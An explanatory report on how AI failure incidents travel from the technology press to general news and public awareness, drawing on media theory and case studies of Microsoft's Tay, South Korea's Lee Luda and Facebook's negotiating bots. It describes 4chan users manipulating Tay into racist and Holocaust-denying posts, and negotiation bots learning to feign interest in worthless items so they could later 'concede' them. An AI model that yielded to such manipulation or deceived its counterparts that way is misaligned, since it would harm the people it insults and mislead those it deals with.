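# How AI failure incidents travel from the technology press to general public awareness

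## How a technical failure becomes public knowledge

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or is alleged to have done so. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting racist messages on Twitter within a day of its release in 2016, is an early and famous example. Most incidents never become famous. A user posts a screenshot or a researcher writes up a flaw, the company fixes it, and only people who follow technology closely hear about it. A few reach newspapers and television within days, and fewer still reach legislators.

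For more than fifty years, scholars of communication, psychology and politics have studied how news and alarm spread, mostly with elections, nuclear accidents and oil spills in mind. Their theories explain the spread of news and alarm about AI fairly well but predict it less well. Research on AI news is newer and consists largely of content analyses, in which researchers code a sample of articles for topic, tone and the people quoted.

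### Four steps and their measures

An AI failure usually becomes public knowledge in four steps. First, someone notices the failure and discloses it. The technology press then reports it, in outlets and newsletters for readers who follow technology, such as The Verge or Ars Technica. Next, newspapers, broadcasters and wire agencies with a general audience pick up the story. Finally, the public hears about it. Incidents sometimes skip a step (a lawsuit can go from the courthouse straight to a wire agency), but the sequence helps identify where a story stalled.

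The date of the first public report is an obvious but incomplete measure of disclosure, since a company may have known of a fault for months before then. Hindsight also biases the measure, because people look for the earliest forum post only after an incident has become famous and so leave out the thousands of similar posts that led nowhere.

Researchers can measure coverage in both the technology and general press by counting articles, but the results depend heavily on which articles they include. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles in three US newspapers that a news database had tagged with AI as a main subject. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) draws on 22,230 articles from the AI pages of ten technology sites. This second collection would miss a story about a chatbot leaking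 data if an editor had filed it under security. Raw counts also give a front-page lead the same weight as a four-line brief. Incident databases have similar gaps because volunteers and researchers compile them mostly from news reports.

The two measures of public awareness are search volume and polls. Search volume, usually from Google Trends, shows when curiosity rose, but it is on a relative scale, so it doesn't show how many people searched, and it misses anyone who heard the story without looking it up. Polls can provide a number if the question is about awareness, which is the share of people who say they have heard of a given system or incident. Concern is the share who say AI worries them, whether or not they know of any incident, and salience is how high the subject ranks among the things they care or vote about. A poll on concern doesn't measure whether people have heard of a particular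 failure. Questions about single incidents are rare, and some respondents will say they have heard of almost anything.

### What makes an incident spread

Agenda setting is the influence of the news media on which subjects people think important. In the classic test, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. Each voter named the two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, the researchers coded the newspapers, magazines and evening broadcasts that served the town, separating major items from minor ones by length and position. The emphasis that major news items placed on the main issues correlated with the voters' own emphasis at +.967.

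That startling number rests on one town and a handful of issues, and McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations did not prove the effect. News and voters could both have been responding to the Vietnam War. Later figures are lower and probably more trustworthy. McCombs reports that most such comparisons give correlations of +.50 or better, including +.78 between news magazine coverage and answers to Gallup's question on the most important problem over the 1960s. If the theory holds for AI, public attention should follow the amount and prominence of coverage, not the severity of the failure. Why one incident gets coverage and another does not is a separate question.

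A technical failure becomes public knowledge partly because journalists read each other. The influence of one outlet's choice of stories on what other outlets cover is called intermedia agenda setting. *A network perspective on intermedia agenda-setting* (2020) lists earlier findings that The New York Times and The Washington Post can set the agenda of other outlets, and that the news agency ANP has a similar effect on the Dutch press. In *Intermedia Agenda Setting during the 2016 and 2020 U.S. Presidential Elections*, Chen, Liu and colleagues found that US outlets were still largely aligned on broad topics despite the fragmentation of the media. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, told Straight Arrow News about a "swarming effect" among reporters who share a social media timeline, in *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. A single story from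 a wire agency or a leading newspaper would therefore probably bring an incident to more people's attention than a dozen mentions in specialist newsletters.

Editors also discard most of what reaches them. McCombs and Shaw estimated that a newspaper uses about 15% of the material available on a given day. Editors choose by criteria called news values. In 1965 the Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge drew up the first well-known list of these from foreign news in Norwegian papers, and it included unexpectedness, lack of ambiguity, negativity, elite people and a story one can tell about a person. In the years of the Tea Party protests, Pew Research Center found that bloggers similarly gravitated toward stories that stirred emotion and that people could make personal. A chatbot that insults a named user fits these criteria much better than a credit model that misjudges thousands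 of applicants by a few points each, though the credit model may do more harm.

A frame is the account of cause, blame and remedy that a news report gives for an event. The political scientist Robert Entman, whose 1993 definition became standard, illustrated it with the Cold War, when US news presented foreign civil wars as a problem, communist rebels as the cause, and American support for the other side as the remedy. In *Agenda-Setting Research*, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how their own field moved closer to framing as it went from studying which issues the news makes prominent to studying which attributes of those issues it makes prominent. Framing theory is better at explaining how an incident is understood than whether it spreads. The same chatbot outburst can be reported as a story about pranksters, a careless company or a dangerous technology, and in each version a different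 official would be expected to act. The best guess is that an incident spreads further when it fits a story that readers already know.

Risk researchers instead began by asking why some hazards that experts rate as small cause an uproar. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed that information about a hazard passes through "stations", including scientists, news media, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends. Each station strengthens some signals, weakens others and attaches its own symbols before passing the message on. The public's response then has secondary effects, such as regulation, lost sales or distrust of other technologies. The paper's example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The radioactivity released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the utility, brought stricter rules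 and hardened opposition to nuclear power around the world. The process can also dampen alarm about serious hazards, as it did with indoor radon and driving without a seat belt.

On this account, an incident should spread when many different stations repeat it and when it carries a strong symbol. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an earlier experiment that offers some support. People passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the perceived risk grew along the way. But the framework can explain any outcome after the fact, as either amplification or attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues themselves called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict anything.

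The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1987 that public reaction to an event depends on its signal value, or how far people read it as a sign of worse to come, regardless of the harm it did. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little stir beyond their families because trains are familiar, while a minor accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause a much greater one. AI is unfamiliar and its future is uncertain, so Slovic's argument implies that harmless but eerie behaviour should attract more public attention than harmful but mundane failure.

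How far an incident spreads also depends on its timing. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle, using American concern about pollution as his main example. A problem exists for years before an event alarms the public and makes people eager to fix it. Interest fades once they learn what the fix would cost, and attention then stays low for a long time even though the problem remains. An incident should therefore spread more easily while the public is eager for a fix than two years later. AI has not followed a single cycle. In the counts by Vicsek and colleagues, coverage in the three US newspapers rose from about 2016, peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT.

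Some events also push an issue onto the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls these focusing events. They are sudden, harmful or potentially harmful, and become known to the public and officials at about the same time. After the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law in 1990 that it had failed to agree on for years. Many AI incidents don't meet the last condition. If forum users learn of a failure in November, technology reporters in January and a senator in March, there is no shared moment of discovery for anyone to act on.

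These theories conflict in places. Strange events that hurt nobody should become widely known more easily if Slovic is right, and events with visible harm should if Birkland is. Repetition should reduce interest if Downs is right, but it should increase belief if Kasperson and colleagues are, since they hold that people trust a claim more when they hear it from several sources. Cases can therefore count for or against these theories, which helps because each theory is so flexible on its own.

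### Who supplies AI news

How a news outlet changes a story depends a good deal on whom its reporters call, and for AI they have mostly called people in industry. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by an industry product, announcement or initiative. According to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, 33% of the unique sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. About a sixth as many came from government as from industry. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* gives the 33% as a share of articles instead, but a share of sources is the more natural reading.

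The Canadian evidence covers a longer period, from 2012 to 2021. In *Entraîner l'actualité*, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues analysed 7,244 articles from five publications and interviewed 14 journalists. Close to 45% of the French-language coverage ran in the business pages. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) report in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* that Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who founded a large AI institute in Montreal, appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most-cited critic was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions.

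*Freezing out* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) found that in Canada, scandals over Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition to police, only briefly interrupted the enthusiasm for AI. The paper attributes this to routine reporting. Reporters on a deadline go to the same experts, entrepreneurs and officials, who have reasons to promote the national AI industry, so an argument that is lively among researchers fades before it reaches readers, without anyone having to suppress it. If that is right, many failures known to specialists don't reach general readers because none of a reporter's usual contacts has a motive to press them.

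More recently, Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, sampled New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Civil society organisations accounted for 3.5% of the people mentioned. Barakat does not give the number of articles, so it is hard to know how reliable the percentages are.

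Quoting an executive need not make an article favourable, and Vicsek and colleagues tested how far it does. They coded 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, all from July 2021 to June 2022, for whether benefits or costs dominated. Benefits led in 46% and costs in 37%. The split by source was much wider:

| People cited in the article | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
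|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, plus others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Causation could run either way, since a reporter who sets out to write a critical piece will call critics. The pattern still matters for incidents, because a failure that the developer discloses and explains starts in the top row of the table, while one that a former employee or an activist brings to a newspaper starts nearer the bottom. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles.

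### Too credulous or too alarmed

For years, some critics of this coverage have complained that journalists repeat what the industry tells them, and others, often engineers, have complained that journalists frighten people. Nielsen quotes Zachary Lipton, then a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, calling AI coverage "sensationalised crap". The most persistent advocate of the second complaint is Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who once did public relations for technology companies.

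*Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt's article in Freethink, cites a study of British headlines from early 2023 by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins, in which just 13% concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. She also cites a Guardian writer, who reported that a piece on worst-case scenarios drew five times as many readers as its companion on best-case scenarios, and a Microsoft executive, who described a New York Times article about the company's unsettling Bing chatbot as among the most-read in the paper's history. She argues that reporters seldom mention who funds the warnings about AI. By her account, donors from two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism, have funded hundreds of organisations devoted to the risk of human extinction from AI.

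The evidence about readers shows what people click on, which gives outlets a motive for alarmist coverage but doesn't measure how much of it they publish. The 13% does measure it, but only in headlines, in one country, in the months when ChatGPT was new. Counts of whole articles from several countries point the other way, as does Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors' review of 30 studies, which Nielsen summarises as finding "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". More of the evidence therefore supports the first complaint, but most of that evidence predates ChatGPT, and Weiss-Blatt's claim is about the period after it. Findings for that later period are mixed. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* finds that the technology press has stayed positive on the whole, while both positive and negative sentiment have grown stronger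 since 2022.

The charge of credulity is also somewhat overstated. Vicsek and colleagues found very little grand language in the elite papers and more disappointment than hype, and over half the articles mentioned some shortcoming of AI. When articles cited only people with a stake in the product, drawbacks still dominated 38% of the time in The New York Times, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal, because the Times reporters supplied the criticism themselves.

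The two complaints are compatible, because one is about who speaks and the other is about what they predict. Bengio, the Canadian press's favourite source, signed the alarming open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in AI development. Dandurand and colleagues objected that coverage of the letter overshadowed well-documented harms such as racism and the exploitation of workers. Weiss-Blatt makes nearly the same objection to talk of extinction. So critics on both sides believe that speculation about the future, rosy or dire, crowds out failures that have already happened. This would be important if true, but neither side offers a count that demonstrates it.

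### Whether the technology press leads

The second and third steps of the path depend on the assumption that general news follows the technology press, which many people in the trade take for granted. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* assumes, without testing it, that specialist outlets lead the discussion of AI.

Weiss-Blatt did test it for technology news in general. Her study, from the time of her doctorate, covered 2012, and Newswise's *New research confirms tech blogs set the agenda for the traditional media* summarises the results. She tracked 347 technology keywords across 50 leading websites, grouped into categories such as newspapers, television, magazines and independent blogs. Coverage in the technology blogs came first and strongly predicted coverage in traditional media, but the reverse analysis found no statistically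 significant effect. Google searches rose after the coverage, as the four-step path would suggest.

One reason, based on her interviews, is that bloggers were willing to publish a rumour as long as they labelled it a rumour. A newspaper could then attribute the claim to the blog and protect its own reputation. This arrangement would be very convenient for a newspaper covering an unconfirmed AI failure, because the specialist site would take the risk of being wrong and the newspaper could run the story a day later.

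The study supports only limited conclusions. Newswise says that blogs "caused" the later coverage, but timing alone cannot establish that. If Apple launches a phone, every outlet will write about it, and blogs will just publish sooner. The study is also old, and AI was not among its leading topics. The most serious limitation for this report is that the coverage it tracked was mainly about product launches. Stories about failures, privacy and censorship were too few to appear in the timelines.

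Results from politics suggest that influence often runs both ways. The Institute for Public Relations' *Study shows some blogs affect traditional news media agenda* describes political blogs that took most of their material from traditional media but also gained some influence over it. *Road to the White House* (2020) applies a Granger test to news and Twitter during the US presidential primaries. The test shows whether the past values of one series improve a forecast of another that already uses the second series' own past. Each helped to predict the other over lags of up to 24 hours, but news predicted Twitter more strongly than the reverse.

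Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study of opinion articles after ChatGPT, describes agenda-setting research on AI as limited so far, and existing studies deal mainly with tone and topics rather than with who published first. For AI failures, the order of coverage has to be worked out from the dates of the reports, one incident at a time.

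## Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and South Korea's Lee Luda in 2021

Tay and Lee Luda were chatbots with the personas of young women, and their companies withdrew both soon after launch because of offensive messages. Tay lasted 16 hours on Twitter, made news around the world and had no known legal consequences. A startup in Seoul released Lee Luda in December 2020. It got much less attention abroad, but a South Korean regulator fined the company and a court later awarded damages to users. Much of that difference comes from the data behind each bot, which reporters barely discussed in Tay's case.

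### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft released Tay on Wednesday, 23 March 2016, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The company aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24 and had based it on XiaoIce, its chatbot with millions of users in China. *Tay AI*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, has the most detailed timeline and puts the first tweet at 8:14 am Eastern time. Technology sites announced the bot that day, and The Washington Post ran a feature on how realistic it was. An article in Fortune (2016) repeated Microsoft's promise that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Ordinary product coverage like this dominated British AI reporting in Brennen and Nielsen's sample. Because of it, reporters already knew Tay's account when it went wrong.

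At about 2 pm someone posted about Tay on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, whose users have a reputation for racist provocation. The thread drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of conversations with the bot, many of them about Hitler. Tay would post whatever users told it to repeat, but it produced other messages without that command. When one user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied "it was made up", in a tweet timestamped 10:25 pm in a screenshot. It also posted a sexist insult about Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online harassment, who shared a screenshot and complained that it had taken only hours to ruin the bot. Just after midnight the account posted that it needed sleep, and Microsoft took it offline.

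Accounts differ on when Microsoft began deleting Tay's tweets. Know Your Meme dates this to Wednesday, and The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) dates it to Thursday morning. The timing made little difference because users had already saved screenshots of the tweets.

The Verge published its article within seven hours of the shutdown. It was online by 6:50 am on Thursday, when the site added a note about the deletions. The article credits The Guardian with spotting one of the oddest tweets, in which Tay answered a question about the comedian Ricky Gervais by calling Hitler the inventor of atheism. This credit was probably there from the start, because the two updates listed under the article concern other matters. It was already mid-morning in London, and The Guardian, a general newspaper, had apparently been at least as quick as a leading technology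 site.

The technology press and general news outlets picked up Tay's failure at practically the same time. Microsoft had already given Business Insider a statement by 11:07 am, when Fortune ran Ingram's *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016). The Telegraph, CBS News and Public Radio Tulsa (2016) also carried the story on Thursday, and DW, Germany's international broadcaster, followed on Friday with *A racist machine* (2016).

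Microsoft first admitted that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and promised adjustments. In another statement that Thursday, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the company blamed a "coordinated effort by some users". On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He called the episode a "coordinated attack" but admitted a "critical oversight" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack.

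The story was still on national radio on Sunday, when NPR's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi* (2016) drew on a technology reporter from BuzzFeed. Here the technology press supplied general news with an expert rather than a scoop. Tay came back online by mistake on 30 March and sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, many of them telling users "You are too fast, please take a rest". Meyer (2016) reported the return for Fortune that morning in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*. Microsoft then took the bot offline for good.

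### Why reporters could cover it so quickly

Anyone could read, search and quote Tay's tweets, so reporters did not need a leaked document or a source inside Microsoft. The Verge's writer searched through more than 96,000 of the tweets. Readers did not need technical knowledge either, since someone who had never heard of machine learning could see what was wrong with a tweet praising Hitler. Microsoft also confirmed the failure within hours, so newspapers did not have to rely on rumour.

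The Tay incident closely fits Galtung and Ruge's news values. It was unexpected, negative and easy to understand, and it involved one of the best-known companies in the world. Tay's persona also let journalists tell it as the story of a girl who fell in with a bad crowd. The timing helped too, because the US presidential primaries were under way and one of Tay's most widely quoted tweets called Donald Trump "the only hope we've got".

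The company's fame probably mattered as much as the offence. Ingram recalled that a year earlier Gawker, a news and gossip publisher, had tricked a Coca-Cola bot into retweeting passages of *Mein Kampf*, an episode that few people now remember. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, lists 28 reports for Tay (*Incident 6*) but only five for a Russian chatbot that expressed support for Stalin and violence in October 2017. The counts are rough, but the gap is wide for such similar failures.

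### Trolls, racism and the question of how Tay learned

Half of the 28 headlines about Tay in the AI Incident Database mention racism, Nazis, Hitler or genocide. Five blame trolls, Twitter or users in general. One of these five is from The Washington Post, whose report attributed Tay's behavior partly to trolls from 4chan. Only one headline, by the designer Caroline Sinders, calls Tay an example of bad design.

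In most versions of the story, users "taught" Tay to be racist, but The Verge found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of what someone had told the bot to repeat, which takes no learning. A 2019 retrospective in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, describes the repeat command as a function "built into Tay". If so, Microsoft could have left it out. The remark about Gervais came without any such command, and Know Your Meme describes Tay reusing phrases from some users in conversations with others. That looks more like learning, though nobody outside Microsoft could check.

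It was also unclear what precautions Microsoft had taken. Ingram wrote that the company had apparently installed no automatic filters for racist labels and common expletives, while Lee said it had built "a lot of filtering" and stress-tested the bot. Lee's apology never described the vulnerability the attackers had used. Azeem Azhar, an AI expert whom Ingram quoted, thought that a list of banned terms, a narrower range of replies or human moderators for the first few days would have prevented most of the trouble. The press reported this argument on the first day, but it never became the main story.

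The best count of who took the blame comes from Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*. They coded 56 news stories from Spanish and English-language outlets, both general and technical:

| What the stories said | Share of the 56 stories |
|---|---|
| Twitter users were responsible | 40% |
| Microsoft was responsible | 17% |
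| The cause was a coordinated attack by users | about a third |
| The cause was the interaction between people and the software | 18% |
| The cause was a failure of the machine-learning code | 14% |
| Tay itself was the injured party | 33% |
| Women or ethnic and religious minorities were the injured party | 12% |

The strangest result is in the last two rows, which show that journalists were almost three times as likely to present the chatbot as the victim as they were to present the people it had insulted that way. But Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues give their sampling period as April to November 2016, which would leave out the first week of coverage, so the shares may not describe the earliest reports.

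They conclude that the press adopted Microsoft's version of events. The order of publication suggests that Microsoft had less influence than this. The Verge's article opens by blaming Twitter for corrupting an innocent chatbot, and the site added Microsoft's statement only at 10:52 am, about four hours after the article went online. Unless an editor rewrote the opening later, the account blaming trolls came first and the company then confirmed it. The 4chan thread was also real. Microsoft's wording may have helped that account last, and Peter Lee's admission of an oversight got less attention than the attack, but reporters did not need the company to point them to the trolls.

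Ordinary users explained Tay in similar terms. Neff and Nagy (2016) collected 1,000 tweets about the bot, each from a different person, between 23 March and 6 April for *Talking to Bots*. They read the tweets for recurring themes and found two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim, a naive machine that had reflected human nastiness, millennials or American politics. Others saw it as a threat and compared it with Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. This second reaction fits Slovic's idea of signal value, since these users took a few ugly tweets as a sign of much worse to come.

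Neff and Nagy found both explanations unsatisfying, because one puts all the blame on bad people and the other on runaway technology. Neither gives much weight to Microsoft's decision to release a bot that copied its users on a site with a well-known harassment problem. They point out that functionally similar code had worked acceptably in China, on less public social networks, and they argue that Tay's behaviour came from the combination of software, users and platform. This seems right, but it is hard to fit in a headline. Their study is limited as evidence about the public, because they did not report how many tweets fell under each theme and because people who post under a hashtag about a chatbot are not typical of the public.

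No pollster at the time seems to have asked people whether they had heard of Tay. The closest thing to a measure of awareness is the account's follower count. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reported just over 50,000 followers on 24 March, and Neff and Nagy found 189,000 at the end of April, although the bot had been silent for nearly all of that time. Most of these followers presumably came because of the scandal. They were still a tiny fraction of the US population, but the count leaves out everyone who heard the story on the radio and didn't follow the account.

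No US official appears to have acted either, and Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues found no explicit reference to legal issues in the 56 stories they studied. Tay nearly fits Birkland's description of a focusing event, because the public and officials learned of it on the same day. But the harm was modest, and the troll frame left officials with little to do. If pranksters had corrupted a harmless machine, switching it off was the remedy, and Microsoft had done that before most people heard of Tay.

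Tay lasted longer as an example. Seven of the database's 28 reports date from 2017 or later, and several of these are lists of AI failures or articles about bias. Reporters therefore had a ready comparison when Microsoft's Bing chatbot unsettled its users in 2023 and when Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, posted offensive messages in 2025.

### Lee Luda and the private messages

The Seoul startup Scatter Lab released Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) on Facebook Messenger with the persona of a 20-year-old college student. The bot attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month, according to *South Korea*, an account of the case by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US data protection think tank. That is about one user for every 70 people in the country. In early January 2021, users complained that the bot was making racist, homophobic and ableist remarks.

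Attention then turned to the source of Lee Luda's sentences. Scatter Lab ran two other apps, Text At and Science of Love, which had collected their users' conversations on KakaoTalk, South Korea's most popular messaging service. The company trained Lee Luda on about 9.4 billion of these messages from some 600,000 people, without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. The bot drew its replies from a database of about 100 million messages from women in their twenties, so a user could receive a sentence that a stranger had once typed to a friend or boyfriend.

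This made it much harder to blame users, as Microsoft had done with Tay. Users could provoke Lee Luda, but they had not supplied its replies. The company had chosen the messages behind those replies and used them without their writers' knowledge.

Scatter Lab suspended the chatbot in January. The Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, which the Future of Privacy Forum attributes to media reports. The next day, according to Asia Economy, a Korean business newspaper, civic groups called for strict punishment and argued that society could not rely on companies' goodwill to control AI. Cho's *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy* reported the company's first official apology. Scatter Lab admitted failing to protect personal information in development records it had shared on GitHub, a site where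 programmers publish code. It offered to delete personal data only for users who asked.

The commission announced its decision on 28 April, about 100 days after it began investigating. In *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, Jo lists eight violations of the privacy law and two penalties, of 55.5 million won and 47.8 million won. The penalties totaled about $92,900, or roughly 15 US cents for each person whose messages the company had used.

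The most important violation concerned consent. The two apps' terms mentioned "new service development", and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement to that. The commission ruled that users could not have guessed from this phrase that their private messages would end up in a chatbot. It also found that the company had collected data from children under 14 without their parents' consent, processed information about people's sex lives without separate permission, and kept the data of users who had left. The material on GitHub included 1,431 messages containing 22 first names and 34 locations.

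The decision was the commission's first penalty against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. Its chair, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts had disagreed and that the debate had been more intense than ever before.

### Why only one failure had a legal result

All eight violations concern the handling of personal data. South Korea did not penalize the offensive remarks that made Lee Luda notorious, just as the United States did not penalize Tay's. But the attention those remarks drew led to the discovery of a separate breach that was already illegal.

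Tay involved no such breach. Microsoft said it had built the bot with anonymised public data, and people tweeted at Tay publicly. US law protects most offensive speech, and in 2016 the country had no general federal privacy law and no agency like the Korean commission. But even a regulator with the Korean commission's powers would probably have found little to charge Microsoft with, so the facts of the two cases explain more of the difference than the countries do.

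The institutions still mattered. South Korea had a privacy law with specific rules on consent and a commission to enforce it, so the civic groups knew whom to ask. Publicity also seems to have sped things up. In March 2021, Yoon said in Asia Economy's *Personal Information Protection Commission Chair* that the commission was giving the case priority because of its impact on users and the industry. Unlike a story about trolls, a story about stolen messages made it clear that the commission ought to act.

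Lee Luda also had victims who could sue. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered Scatter Lab to pay damages (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer ordered to compensate victims in privacy-breach class action*). The law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, gives the maximum as 400,000 won per person, which is more than 2,000 times the fine per affected user. The court rejected the company's argument that the training counted as scientific research and so needed no consent. The summary lists the judgment as under appeal.

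The fine was small, but it set a useful precedent for the regulator. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, credits the case with confirming that South Korea's privacy law covers data used to train AI. In January 2025 the commission went further and ordered a model destroyed in a case over payment data.

### What reached English-language news

Much less of this story reached readers outside South Korea. The AI Incident Database has 13 reports on Lee Luda, fewer than half as many as on Tay, even though the Korean case led to an investigation and a fine. One of them, *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021), comes from the English service of Yonhap, South Korea's own news agency. The database's title for the incident mentions offensive remarks towards minority groups but not the data breach for which the regulator fined the company.

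English-language coverage of the fine seems to have appeared mostly in specialist publications. Lee (2021) reported it the same day in *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data* for MLex, a subscription service on regulation, and the business technology site Verdict relied on Yonhap. Lawyers and privacy officers could follow the case closely, but casual newspaper readers in Britain or the United States could easily have missed it.

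Lee Luda's case lacked nearly all the features that helped Tay's spread. The chatbot's remarks were in Korean and appeared in private chats, so a foreign reporter could neither search them nor quote them without a translator. Few people abroad had heard of Scatter Lab. The most serious part of the case depended on three words in an app's terms of service, and the regulator's decision came more than three months after the chatbot went offline. McCombs and Shaw's theory implies that far fewer people abroad heard of Lee Luda than of Tay, but nobody can check this without polls.

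| | Tay | Lee Luda |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported first | Users of Twitter and 4chan, on 23 March 2016 | Users in South Korea, in early January 2021; the first outlet is unclear |
| Days until general news carried it | One at most | No exact figure; less than two weeks in South Korea |
| What carried it there | Public tweets, screenshots and Microsoft's name | Users' complaints, then the use of private messages |
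| Share of the public known to have heard of it | No known poll | No known poll |
| What officials did | No known action | Investigation from 12 January 2021, a fine on 28 April 2021 and court-ordered damages in 2025 |

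## Facebook's negotiating bots in 2017: a false alarm that spread

At the end of July 2017, news outlets in several countries reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented a language only they understood. Unlike Tay and Lee Luda, which offended real people, Facebook's bots harmed nobody. They had drifted away from English during an experiment, and the researchers had changed the training to keep it from happening again. The alarming version still reached tabloids and television nearly seven weeks after Facebook published the research.

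### What the bots learned to do

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained chatbots to bargain in English over a pile of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own private values for the items, which added up to 10 points for the whole pile. Two bots exchanged messages until one signalled a deal. If they then recorded different splits, both scored zero.

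The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between paid online workers. They became fluent in English but compromised too easily. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The reward was the bot's score in the final deal.

That reward did not depend on the wording. If both bots are learning at once, each adapts to the other's habits, and an odd phrase that gets the right response works as well as a proper sentence. Over thousands of conversations, they can drift into a shorthand that people can't follow. The paper covers this in one sentence, which reports that updating both bots "led to divergence from human language".

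To prevent the drift, the researchers let only one bot learn. Its partner was a fixed imitation of a human negotiator, so the learner had to write messages that a model of human English could answer. They also added a round of imitation training after every four reinforcement updates. The best bot beat the imitation-only version by 8.3 points to 4.2 on average. It also outscored people, by 4.6 to 4.2, although about 43% of those negotiations ended without a deal. Some bots learned to feign interest in a worthless item so that they could "concede" it later, which Lewis and colleagues called deceit.

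### From one sentence to an "emergency"

On 14 June, the day Facebook announced the work, general news outlets covered it as an ordinary research result. *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), a wire report, emphasized the new ability in its title. Fortune (2017) interviewed Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, who talked about people agreeing on meeting times and TV channels.

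Facebook's blog post had already made the drift in the bots' language sound more interesting by saying that they "developed their own language for negotiating". The paper had called it only "divergence". The post also explained the remedy, but people remembered the phrase "their own language".

Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic seems to have been the first to build a story on the drift. On 16 June, Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) quoted her describing "a buried line" that offered "a remarkable glimpse at the future of language". Her second article, published the next week and reprinted by Nextgov as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), included a transcript that is not in the paper, in which a bot called Alice keeps repeating that "balls have zero to me to me to me". LaFrance kept the researchers' explanation for the change, that they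 wanted bots able to talk to Facebook's users. She also interviewed the linguist Mark Liberman, who said this was "probably not" a new and lasting kind of language.

On 19 June The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) added that the bots had begun to "deviate from the scripted norms" and had created their language "without human input". Neither phrase fits the experiment, since the bots had no script and had learned from thousands of human conversations. The wording is distinctive enough to trace, and a close variant appeared on 31 July in TechSpective (2017), a Forbes contributor's site, which said the bots had "deviated from the script" in a language "developed without human input".

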